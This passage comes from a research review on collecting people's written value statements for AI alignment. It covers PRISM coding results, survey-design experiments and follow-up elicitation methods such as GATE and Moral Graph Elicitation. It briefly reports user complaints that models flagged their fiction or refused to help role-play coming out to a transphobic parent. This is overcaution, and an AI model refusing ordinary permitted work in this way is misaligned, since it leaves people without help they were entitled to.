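The third version gives Ana a case in which she has asked an AI whether her story is ready to send to a magazine, and the ending is weak. Asked what the reply should be like, she writes, "It should tell me the ending doesn't work and explain why. It shouldn't rewrite it unless I ask."

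A developer now wants to use each answer to predict which of two responses she would prefer:

| Pair of responses | General question | Question with contexts | Concrete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tax rule or invented one | Settled | Settled | Not settled |
| Formal email to a client or chatty one | Not settled | Settled | Not settled |
| Frank reply about her story or flattering one | Unclear | Unclear | Settled |
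| Explanation of the weak ending or a full rewrite | Not settled | Not settled | Settled |

Under the first two versions, it is unclear how to judge the flattering reply, because "accurate" counts against it and "polite" might count in its favour. Ana had to choose between accuracy and politeness only when she was given the case. But the case gave her no reason to mention invented facts, which she cares about at least as much, and the developer still has to guess whether she wants the same frankness about a client email.

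Ana's remark about formality at work is true, but an accountant with no view on the matter could have written the same sentence after reading the same example. If the researcher had asked the general question first and then given two or three cases, she would have settled most of these pairs without reading any example of a context.

### Answer boxes, length and effort

PRISM asked for two to five sentences, and the answers averaged about 40 words. How much people write depends partly on features of the page that are easy to change. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009), in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, tested several of these features in three surveys of Washington State University undergraduates between 2003 and 2006, with 1,054 to 1,528 respondents each. They randomly assigned students to different versions of the same questions. They also analysed early and late repliers separately,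 reasoning that late repliers were probably less motivated.

The researchers counted themes and elaboration as well as words. A theme is a separate point that answers the question, while elaboration is further detail about a point already made. One student wrote 45 words about why they had chosen the university, all about the people there and their school spirit, so the answer had one theme with elaboration. The value statement "accurate and polite" has two themes and no elaboration. Explaining what the writer means by "accurate" would be elaboration, which a developer often needs more than another adjective.

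Doubling the size of the answer box made no significant difference to what early repliers wrote. With the larger box, late repliers wrote about three to seven more words, and in some comparisons also covered more themes or elaborated more often. Adding a sentence that told students the box did not limit the length of their answer had a larger effect. Among late repliers with a small box, the average answer rose from 26 to 45 words, and the share who elaborated rose from 48% to 75%.

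Introductions that stressed the importance of the question, or asked students to take their time, also worked. For one question, Smyth and colleagues compared four versions:

| Introduction | Words (early / late) | Themes (early / late) | Elaborated (early / late) | Seconds (early / late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 / 23 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 46% / 38% | 59 / 52 |
| "Important" | 37 / 37 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 53% / 57% | 78 / 77 |
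| "Take your time" | 38 / 31 | 3.0 / 2.3 | 60% / 61% | 80 / 71 |
| Both | 43 / 38 | 3.0 / 2.7 | 64% / 59% | 86 / 86 |

With the "important" introduction, late repliers wrote about as much as early ones, which suggests that they had more to say but had lacked the motivation to write it. Asking students to take their time led more of them to elaborate but did not significantly increase the number of themes. On another question with a large box, however, the "important" introduction had no significant effect on words, themes or elaboration. In an earlier survey, an introduction that combined both messages raised the share of students who skipped the question by four to six percentage points, although in the last survey the same combination reduced skipping among early repliers. *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, by Zuell, Menold and Koerber, reports a randomised experiment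 in which a motivating text also led more students to answer.

In *Effects of Cover Letter Subject Line and Open-ended Question Response Area*, a six-line box drew more words than a one-line box but no more topics. Dividing the space into several boxes seems to draw out more topics. In *Visual Design and Cognition in List-Style Open-Ended Questions in Web Probing* (Meitinger and Kunz, 2024), people given several small boxes mentioned more themes, and a greater variety of them, than people given one large box. People presumably take five boxes as a request for five points. For value statements, this layout could produce five separate adjectives instead of a single wish with its reasons and exceptions. A developer who wants both a range of wishes and the reasoning behind them could provide several boxes and ask for an explanation in each.

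None of these experiments asked about AI, and Smyth and colleagues warn that students may read written instructions more carefully than other people do. Unlike the participants in these experiments, PRISM's were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. Ellis and Huang countered that incentive by keeping people on the writing page for at least 60 seconds, so finishing sooner saved no time. They also paid a bonus that could depend on how well the AI agent chose when following the person's instructions. Both measures are plausible, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much either one helped.

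PRISM's request for two to five sentences may itself have constrained the answers. Someone with one firm wish has to add a second sentence, and someone with ten has to drop several or compress them into a list. An experiment that removed the limit for randomly chosen participants would show whether people more often pad their answers or cut them.

### What comes before the question

An earlier question can direct attention just as an example does. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which economists deliberately change the order of questions so that some people have a particular issue in mind when they reach an open question. The answers can then show what each group is thinking about. Someone who has just answered questions about AI and misinformation would probably write more about accuracy than someone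 who has just answered questions about loneliness.

The main decision about order is whether people write their value statements before or after they see AI responses. PRISM's participants wrote first, when some had little experience to draw on. People who write afterwards can describe faults they have just seen. Haaland and colleagues warn that reasons given after a decision may be rationalisations, but they also cite research in which people accurately described important parts of how they made decisions. To find out which order captures people's preferences better, a researcher would have to assign the order at random and test how well each set of statements predicts later choices.

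The order of options in a list also affects answers, and the direction of the effect depends on whether people read or hear the list. *Measurement*, a text on ageing and self-report, explains that readers think most about the early options, whereas listeners have more time to think about the last. People are therefore more likely to choose an option they find reasons to support if it comes first on a screen or last in a spoken interview. In PRISM, the order of the slider statements had only a small effect on the ratings. The order of examples in an open question may have a similar effect, but the experiments on lists do not test that.

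### The language of the question

All of PRISM's participants answered in English, though about two-fifths were not native speakers. People writing in a second language may use a familiar word such as "good" or "polite" where they would be more precise in their first. They may also copy more of the question's wording, since it supplies correct phrases. PRISM cannot separate these possible effects from those of differences in culture, education or experience with AI.

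When people in different countries answer in different languages, it is hard to tell whether the language changed their answers. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) presented 829 people with a medical, financial or educational setting and asked each of them to choose 11 times between two AI systems with different traits. Participants in the United States and Australia used English, those in China used Simplified Chinese and those in Germany used German. If German participants chose differently from Australians, the cause could be the country, the language or the translation. A researcher could isolate the effect of language by recruiting bilingual people in one country and assigning the language at random.

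Word choice can also matter within one language. PRISM told people to describe an AI's "personality traits", a phrase that treats the model somewhat like a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether such language changes answers to fixed questions, such as who is responsible when a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Even if it does, developers who collect value statements would still need to know whether it also leads people to ask for a warmer or more human assistant.

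### For oneself or for everyone

PRISM's question does not make clear whether respondents should answer for themselves or for all users. PRISM asks what the AI should consistently do, which could mean for all its users, but also what content "you" do not want to see. The answers vary accordingly, with one person asking the AI not to show "me" anything vile and others wanting it to suit the user's age, a wish on behalf of children.

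The closest evidence on this choice comes from a study by Bell and colleagues, in which 51 people compared whole lists of principles. They said which list they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI behaviour for the US population, and explained both answers. The choices hardly changed: 41 people preferred one particular list for themselves, and 40 preferred that list for governing. The reasons changed more. Seven people mentioned fairness when they chose for themselves, and 13 did when they chose for the population. Mentions of safety rose from five to eight, mentions of tone fell from nine to five, and mentions of factuality stayed about level, at 19 and 18.

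This fits the idea that people think of harm to others when choosing for the public and of their own comfort when choosing for themselves. But a shift of six people out of 51 could be due to chance. Each person also answered both questions, and some may have looked for a new reason the second time to avoid repeating themselves. They were explaining a choice between two finished lists, so the study doesn't show how value statements they wrote themselves would have differed.

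Whether users answer for themselves or for everyone affects how a developer can use the text. Suppose someone enjoys crude jokes but thinks a public assistant should avoid them. If they answer for everyone, they will ask for clean language, and a preference model that uses this statement to predict their own choices will wrongly predict that they dislike crude jokes. If they answer for themselves and the developer trains one assistant for all users, their answer will favor crude jokes for other people too. Two separate questions would let this person state both wishes, but would take a few more minutes to answer.

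## What short answers leave vague or unsaid

Even a well-worded question usually gets only a few sentences in reply. Suppose someone writes, "Be honest and kind, and don't swear." A developer who uses this statement to choose between AI responses will face four problems: one word has several meanings, the two values aren't ranked, the rule may have exceptions, and everything else is left out.

People mean different things by "honest". The talk *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes three people who all value honesty. One asks whether they can fully endorse their own words, another whether listeners might take the words to mean something stronger, and the third whether rigorous methods support the claim. The speaker also gives an example of vague writing by professionals, a principle Anthropic wrote for Claude that uses "freedom" without defining it.

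The statement also doesn't rank honesty and kindness. A user might ask whether their dog would have survived if they had gone to the vet a day earlier. If the true answer is "probably", an honest reply may hurt. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, a 2026 paper on interpretation in AI alignment, argues that people who share a principle can reasonably judge a case differently, because the principle's scope, weight and relation to other principles remain open.

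A user who asks an AI not to swear may have left a condition unstated. They might want clean language by default but expect a gangster to swear in a crime story they request, or they might not want to see swearing anywhere.

The writer doesn't mention privacy, the length of replies or whether the AI should sound like a person. They may not care about these things, may take them for granted or may not have thought of them.

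### How the PRISM statements were sorted into values

The most detailed evidence on these gaps comes from Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who analysed all 1,500 PRISM instructions. One researcher read every instruction and labelled 400 without a fixed list of categories. The team then had a language model build its own list. Its first categories were useful, but they became too broad or redundant as it processed more instructions, and it rarely corrected them.

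The researchers therefore adapted an existing list, ValueCompass, which draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They added categories for sounding human and for seeking a relationship with the user. They changed three existing categories, including "social order", which became a category for guardrails, the restrictions on what an AI will say or do.

The final list had about 50 values. For each answer, the researcher recorded 1 if the person wanted a value, −1 if they wanted its opposite and 0 if the mention was mixed or unclear. She coded all 1,500 answers, and so did a language model. A second person independently coded a tenth of them. The first researcher's coding gives these counts for some of the main values:

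| Value | Wanted | Mixed or unclear | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 729 (49%) | 0 | 0 |
| Supportive, kind or caring | 348 (23%) | 8 | 6 |
| Useful for solving problems | 334 (22%) | 0 | 0 |
| Polite | 331 (22%) | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 (21%) | 10 | 0 |
| Easy to understand | 291 (19%) | 0 | 1 |
| Thinking carefully and critically | 276 (18%) | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the person or situation | 183 (12%) | 3 | 17 |
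| Sounding or acting human | 131 (9%) | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 (7%) | 18 | 38 |
| Taking positions and influencing users | 12 (1%) | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness is the only value that more than a quarter of people requested. The requests add up to about 4,160, or nearly three per person, although some phrases counted towards two values. Unless people say which of their requests matters most, a developer has to guess which to prioritize when they conflict. For example, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an experiment in which making a model warmer also made it less accurate.

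### What people mean by "truthful"

Most people who asked for truthfulness used only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves wanted different things. Some asked the AI to gather facts from all sides so that users could form their own opinions. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned processes such as peer review and fact-checking. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or objected to "political correctness" that got in its way. Many also asked the AI to admit when it was unsure.

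Suppose a user asks whether homework helps young children. One reply reports what most education researchers think and cites their work. Another describes how researchers, teachers and parents disagree, then leaves the user to decide. Both can be accurate, and which one a person prefers probably depends on whether they want expert consensus or all sides of the debate. If they have written only "be factual", a developer can't tell which they would choose.

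Users who ask for truthfulness may mean different things by it, but almost all of them would reject a reply that invents a statistic. The vagueness matters when accurate replies differ in what they include or which sources they rely on. To see what people talked about, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 random PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim. Most of the questions and answers concerned recommendations, emotions, politics or morals. They found only 12 responses with factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

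So a request for facts may give a developer little guidance in many conversations. But the sample is small, and PRISM asked people to spend two-thirds of their conversations on values or controversial subjects, which may involve fewer checkable facts than everyday use.

"Unbiased" is similarly ambiguous. Many of the 265 people who opposed an AI that influences users wanted it to be neutral. When they named a bias, some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one. A reply that seems neutral to one of these people could seem biased to another in the way they complained about.

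### Traits that some people want and others reject

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also calculated a controversy score for each value, which is the number of people for it or the number against it, whichever is smaller, divided by the number who mentioned it. An even split with no mixed answers gives 0.5, and complete agreement gives 0. The score is 0.33 (76/229) for sounding human and 0.23 (38/162) for guardrails. A few values scored as high or higher, but far fewer people mentioned them. Spiritual life, for example, scored 0.5 because one person wanted it and one opposed it.

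Someone who writes only "be friendly" could want anything from good manners to a virtual friend. Of the 229 people who mentioned human likeness, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed or unclear views. Many of those in favour wanted a warm tone or natural conversation, and some wanted emotional support. One knew that an AI has no feelings but thought that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few worried that it might replace human relationships.

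Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, while opponents objected to censorship or "watered down" answers. People with mixed views often wanted conditions. Some had seen a model flag their own fiction as harmful, and many wanted to be able to override a restriction after reading a warning. One person described being frustrated when a model refused to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. Others wanted rules without exceptions, such as never refusing to discuss a topic, so a developer cannot assume that every firm rule has an unstated exception.

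These disagreements affect how safely a developer can guess what people want on a topic they didn't mention. Nobody opposed truthfulness, so it is reasonable to assume that someone who doesn't mention it still wants it. But 1,271 people did not mention human likeness. If their views were split like those of the people who did, an assistant that always tried to sound human would displease about a third of them. They may instead have weaker views or a different balance of views, and a developer can't tell from their statements.

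### Why silence does not show indifference

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale list nine values that nobody requested: wealth, forgiveness, inner harmony, meaning in life, returning favours, self-respect, a sense of belonging, social recognition and a world of beauty. Their table shows no requests for a tenth, democracy. The codebook defines most of these values as qualities of the AI itself. "Inner harmony" means that the AI is at peace with itself, "wealth" that it earns money for its developers, and "democracy" that it takes part in democracy. Few people would think to ask a chatbot for any of these, so the lack of requests doesn't show that people don't care about forgiveness or democracy in their own lives.

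An unmentioned wish is harder to interpret when it would make sense for an AI. Only 41 of the 1,500 people mentioned privacy, and 30 of those 41 asked for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may hold preferences they don't mention, and suggest that people often omit things AI systems already do well. But more than a fifth of people asked for politeness, which surprised the researchers because most assistants were already polite.

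PRISM's slider ratings offer a partial check. Chen and colleagues report these averages for the participants who went on to have conversations, and the categories in the two columns match only roughly:

| Quality | Average importance (0–100) | Requested in own words |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or useful | 89.6 | 22% |
| Factual or truthful | 88.7 | 49% |
| Safe | 80.5 | 21% |
| Multiple viewpoints | 76.0 | 10% |
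| Creative | 69.8 | 9% |

As with accuracy, most people who didn't mention multiple viewpoints probably still cared about them. Even if everyone who asked for them had rated them 100, the average rating among the rest would have been about 73.

People also change their statements when invited to. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning participants the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed that the text still represented their preferences, but 248 edited it, so at least 206 people both endorsed their statement and changed it. A language model sorted the edits into types, including new exceptions, rules for particular situations and stronger demands for accuracy. Some edits only tidied the wording, and others may reflect nearly two more years of using AI. But many of the exceptions people added to statements they still endorsed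 were probably things they had left out the first time.

Treating silence as indifference could also mislead a developer about whole groups. In an exploratory analysis that accounted for other characteristics, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that Latin American participants were about 13 percentage points less likely to request truthfulness, while people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to. The researchers caution that these differences in what people mentioned might disappear if a survey asked about truthfulness directly. A developer who took them as differences in what people want might give Latin American users a less accurate assistant.

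*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing code changes written by AI, followed the safer rule that a blank answer to an optional question does not mean the person lacks the view in question.

### How closely readers agree

A statement can also seem clear to each reader and still mean different things to them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two readers will sometimes agree by chance:

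κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases where the readers agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two people read 200 statements, and each marks 100 of them as asking for truthfulness. They would agree on half by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Now suppose each marks only 20 statements for a rarer value. They would agree on 82% by chance, mostly because both would leave the same statements unmarked, so they need to agree on 91% to reach a kappa of 0.5. At that kappa, the second reader would have marked 75 of the first reader's 100 statements for truthfulness, but only 11 of the first reader's 20 for the rarer value.

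Agreement between the two people who coded the PRISM statements was a kappa of 0.49, as a weighted average across the values. Agreement between a person and the model was 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 across all 1,500 statements. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these figures as moderate.

The model's slightly higher figure does not show that the model read the statements better than the second person did. The sample had only about 150 statements, and the first researcher had seen the model's results before she did her full coding. She noticed that this made her more alert to requests for obedience, and it may have affected her in ways she didn't notice. The second person worked independently of the model's results, so 0.49 is the cleaner figure.

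Some of the disagreement came from the codebook, the list of values and their definitions. The two coders seem to have had different but consistent ideas of what counted as support or customisation. Some categories also overlapped. A request to "be helpful" could count as support or usefulness, and a request to admit uncertainty counted as both careful thinking and being easy to understand. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale expect that coders would agree more if they developed the codebook together and discussed difficult cases.

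Other studies show that coders can agree more closely on short answers. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, two people using a shared codebook reached kappas between 0.91 and 0.97. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) collected answers of one or two sentences about AI personality. Its coders' agreement was initially 0.68 for comments on personality traits and 0.71 for those on the overall experience. After the coders discussed their disagreements and clarified the definitions, agreement rose to 0.82 on traits but fell to 0.61 on the overall experience. Because the subjects and codebooks differed, we can't infer from these results how much a better codebook would have helped with PRISM.

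The counting method also affects how common a wish appears to be. Bell and colleagues found factual themes in 33.1% of the PRISM statements by searching for keywords, while Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found them in 49% by reading. A keyword search can miss someone who asks the AI not to make up an answer. For fairness, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 11.5% and 12%. In PRISM-X, a model grouped the returning participants' wishes and put 42.2% of these people in a category called "personalised guidance". Only 12% of the full sample had asked for customisation in the hand coding, but the model's category was broader and included requests for knowledgeable help.

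Any system that learns from value statements also has to interpret them. Moderate agreement may be enough to find out what a crowd broadly wants. The first researcher and the model shared nine of their ten most frequent values, even though the model assigned values more freely. Predicting one person's choices is harder, because the developer has to interpret a single statement correctly, with no other people's statements to offset a mistake.

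Moderate agreement among readers also makes a model's interpretation hard to test. If two careful people disagree about whether someone wants a personalised assistant, a model that matches one of them is not clearly right. A developer could have several people read a sample of statements and treat the disputed ones as uncertain. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that ambiguity can arise when someone writes a rule and when someone applies it, and that it then passes into the training signal. An AI labeller that has to pick a response will fill the gaps with its own assumptions.

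### Whether brief answers show what matters most

Short answers may be useful because people with room for only a few sentences will write about what matters most to them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale partly agree. They think these "top of mind" answers capture what people consider most important when nobody questions them systematically, but note that the many demands for accuracy may reflect media coverage of AI systems that make things up.

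The slider ratings give this reply some support. The five qualities come in the same order in both columns of the table, except that helpfulness and factuality swap places. The PRISM-X results also suggest that the answers were more than a reaction to that month's news. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet only one of the 20 groups of wishes, personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

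These results mostly concern the group as a whole. An individual who mentions politeness but not safety may care more about safety but not have thought of it. It also doesn't mean much that 92% of people still endorsed their statements, since few would disown a request for accurate and polite answers.

Knowing someone's main concern may not be enough to choose between two responses. If a person cares most about accuracy, a developer can reject a reply that contains an invented statistic. But when that person asks about homework, the developer still doesn't know whether they want the experts' conclusion or an account of how the experts disagree.

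## Follow-up questions and interviews

A follow-up question can clarify a short answer, but only if people who mean different things by that answer would respond differently. Suppose someone has written "Be factual and don't waffle", and a developer wants to know whether "factual" means giving the expert consensus or presenting all sides of a debate. Asking how much the person cares about facts won't help, because people who mean either one would say "a lot".

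### How a system chooses what to ask

A system that asks its own follow-up questions looks for something the person's answers leave unclear, then asks about it or shows a case where two readings of those answers lead to different choices. After each reply, it updates its prediction of what the person wants and either continues or stops.

Marek, an invented respondent, wrote the statement above. The system shows him two replies about whether homework helps young children, one giving the expert consensus and the other presenting all sides. Marek picks the first and adds, "But if it's politics, I want both sides."

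Suppose the system initially gives each reading of "factual" a 50% chance. People who want expert consensus pick the first reply 90% of the time, and people who want all sides pick it 20% of the time. After Marek picks the first reply, the probability that he wants consensus is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. A case about an invented statistic would have left it at 50%, because both groups would reject the statistic equally often. His comment adds an exception that the system could not have inferred from his choice alone.

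Some subjects are both scientific and political, so it is unclear whether the exception covers them. The system asks about one, vaccine safety, and Marek replies, "That's science. Tell me what the research says." The system then drafts a fuller statement for him to approve: "On questions that research can answer, tell me what most experts conclude and how sure they are, even if the subject is controversial. On political choices, set out the main positions without picking one. Keep it short."

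Marek approves it. A developer can now choose between the two homework replies, and between a neutral and a one-sided reply about taxes. The statement doesn't settle whether the model should take a position on banning homework, which is partly a research question and partly a political one. The system could ask about that too, but each new question takes up Marek's time and is likely to settle fewer of the choices he will face than the last.

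Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, express this trade-off as a quantity to minimise, averaged over people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the text the person provides, and C(s) is the effort it takes them, such as the number of words they type. The person's own judgements are f, the model's predictions from the text are f̂(s), and A measures the gap between the two. The weights α and β set how much the gap and the effort matter. Another question is worth asking if it is likely to reduce the weighted gap by more than it increases the weighted effort. Nobody calculated this during the experiments, which instead stopped after five minutes.

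### Generative active task elicitation

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a description of the subject and all the questions and answers so far. They told it to write a short, jargon-free question that would reveal the most new information. GPT-4 thus judged which question would be most informative without the probability calculations used in Marek's example.

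In three separate versions, GPT-4 invented borderline cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. The researchers had also tried letting people converse freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself or stray from the task.

The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each participant used one method on one topic for up to five minutes. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences without any follow-up, and two more groups, for the article topic only, rated existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of test cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 email addresses.

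GPT-4 read each person's paragraph or answers and predicted their judgements as probabilities. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much the average score had improved after each minute, compared with predictions made without any information about the person. They took the area under the curve of improvement over time, which rewards methods that raise the score quickly.

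In the 2023 version, follow-ups beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons on one measure and seven on another, although only some of the differences were statistically significant. In the final version, which Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, open questions significantly outperformed paragraphs for articles and email addresses. The difference was not significant for moral reasoning, the subject closest to a value statement. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

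The advantage was also smaller and less often significant when only predictions made after the full five minutes were compared. Follow-up questions seem to have drawn out useful information sooner and then added little. Answering follow-up questions took no more mental effort than writing a paragraph, and often took less.

The people who wrote paragraphs had not realised how much they were leaving out. Before and after seeing the test cases, they rated how well their text covered their preferences on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral reasoning. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Showing people concrete cases can reveal such gaps while they can still correct their statements.

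Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, did not improve every part of the method. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o make predictions from the same exchanges, open questions still did best for articles but fell behind for email addresses. GPT-4o took careless answers more literally than GPT-4 did. For example, one person had said that an address did not need a dot after the @ sign. GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept an ordinary address with a dot there, but GPT-4o predicted that they would reject it.

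A model can also ask too many questions about one topic. Mixtral, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on articles overall, but it tended to keep asking about whatever a person mentioned first. One participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten further questions about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience "in post-apocalyptic scenarios". Each question followed from the previous answer, but together they revealed almost nothing about what else the person liked to read.

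Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 each person's text as extra input when it made its predictions, a method called conditioning. They did not train a model on any of the answers.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

GATE's questions are meant to improve its predictions. In Moral Graph Elicitation, people instead explain the reasons behind their judgements and then compare one another's values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tested it on 500 Americans recruited to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

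Each participant chose one of three requests to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

The chatbot tried to find out what the person pays attention to when making a similar choice. If someone gave a slogan or rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admire. It then checked whether each consideration mattered to the person in itself or only as a means to something else.

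GPT-4 used the answers to write a value card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity" says that ChatGPT should spark genuine curiosity, and lists signs of interest and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. That gives a developer more specific guidance than "be encouraging" does. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

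In the next stage, each participant compared values by reading three short stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another. In one story, a parent who had tried to instil discipline realises that the aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to it. Participants answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. The researchers call a new value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new one clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else.

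When most people agreed that moving from one value to another was wise, the researchers linked the first to the second. Their "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. A value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than a low-ranked one, so the ranking combines people's judgements even when they voted on different pairs.

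Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is one value in one scenario, so it illustrates the idea but does not establish it.

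The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Participants also responded more favourably than two comparison groups of 300 people who used Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on them.

Evidence that the cards apply to new situations is weaker. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards that other people had written for the same scenario as the participant's, and 38.3% of those written for a different scenario. The researchers conclude that the values carry over from one subject to another. But the software had already picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, and cards too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework would produce much the same result.

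The researchers outlined how to train a model on the graph but left the training to later work. The satisfaction figures therefore cover only the interview and the graph, and nobody in the trial judged responses from a model trained on either.

### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, use follow-ups to build a separate preference model for each person. They first tested this in a simple simulated world with four orchards, each belonging to one software agent that earns rewards for picking apples. Participants had to teach the system when one of these agents was behaving "respectfully" towards its neighbours.

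The system starts with more than 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour. It groups similar recordings and shows the participant a typical one from each group. The participant explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.

A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. For example, it might guess that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggest two other features: whether the agent picks up garbage and whether it takes other agents' apples. The person says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter. If their view has changed, they can go back and explain the first recordings again.

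Next, the model predicts how the person would label recordings they haven't seen, and asks about the one it is least sure of. It measures uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02, and asking about that recording would probably waste time. The full method continues until U for the most uncertain recording falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, participants went through each loop at most once to save time, and the dialogue still took 16 minutes on average.

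The finished preference model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and decides whether a new recording fits the person's definition. Blair and colleagues tested it on 21 people from the University of Waterloo, and then on nine others who decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. They compared it with a language model that read people's explanations without the reflective part of the dialogue, and with small neural networks that learned only from labels:

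| Preference model | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. Participants defined respect in very different ways. Together they used 12 features, and only one pair relied on the same set. A pooled model therefore learned nothing useful, while the dialogue did better with only four examples than training on 30 labels did. People agreed more about the car dilemmas, where the networks did much better than the dialogue. Talking to each person seems most worthwhile when people disagree and the developer has few labels from each of them.

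Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, report the same numbers of participants and the same results as the 2024 paper, so they do not confirm it independently. In the 2024 paper, the model without reflection read only the explanations that people gave at the start, but in the 2025 paper it also received the uncertain case that the system asked about later. If the 2024 description is right, part of the gain may come from one extra example. The papers also name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and GPT-3.5 in 2025. Neither study used the preference models to train an agent.

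### Longer interviews and larger samples

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI interviewers in ordinary surveys and interviews. These tests show more about answer quality and dropout than the small alignment experiments do. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a chatbot asked follow-up questions within a written survey. People gave more specific, detailed and informative answers, though not on every measure or in every group. Slightly more people dropped out after the first follow-up than in a standard survey. Those who stayed rated the experience only slightly lower, even after several follow-ups. The study recommends using open follow-ups sparingly because they take more effort than questions that ask people to confirm an interpretation.

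A model can easily produce a longer interview by asking more questions. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares 20 chat interviews led by an AI with 21 led by people. The AI-led interviews yielded an average of 3,244 characters, against 1,968 for the human-led ones. But individual answers were not significantly longer, and seven of the AI-led interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions. Five people skipped questions from the AI, while nobody skipped one from a human interviewer. They may have been less engaged or found it easier to refuse a machine.

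*AInterviewer* (2026) compares human-led and AI-led interviews with students about how they seek academic help. Specificity scores averaged 3.8 for the human-led interviews and 3.5 for the AI-led ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's statistics on length are almost identical to those in *Can AI interview?*, so the two papers may well analyse the same interviews. If so, the direct comparison with human interviewers is based on about 40 people.

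AI interviewers also work by telephone. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), 86% of the people who completed a survey described the experience as neutral or positive, though this figure excludes anyone who hung up early. Those who completed a shorter survey were more likely to be positive.

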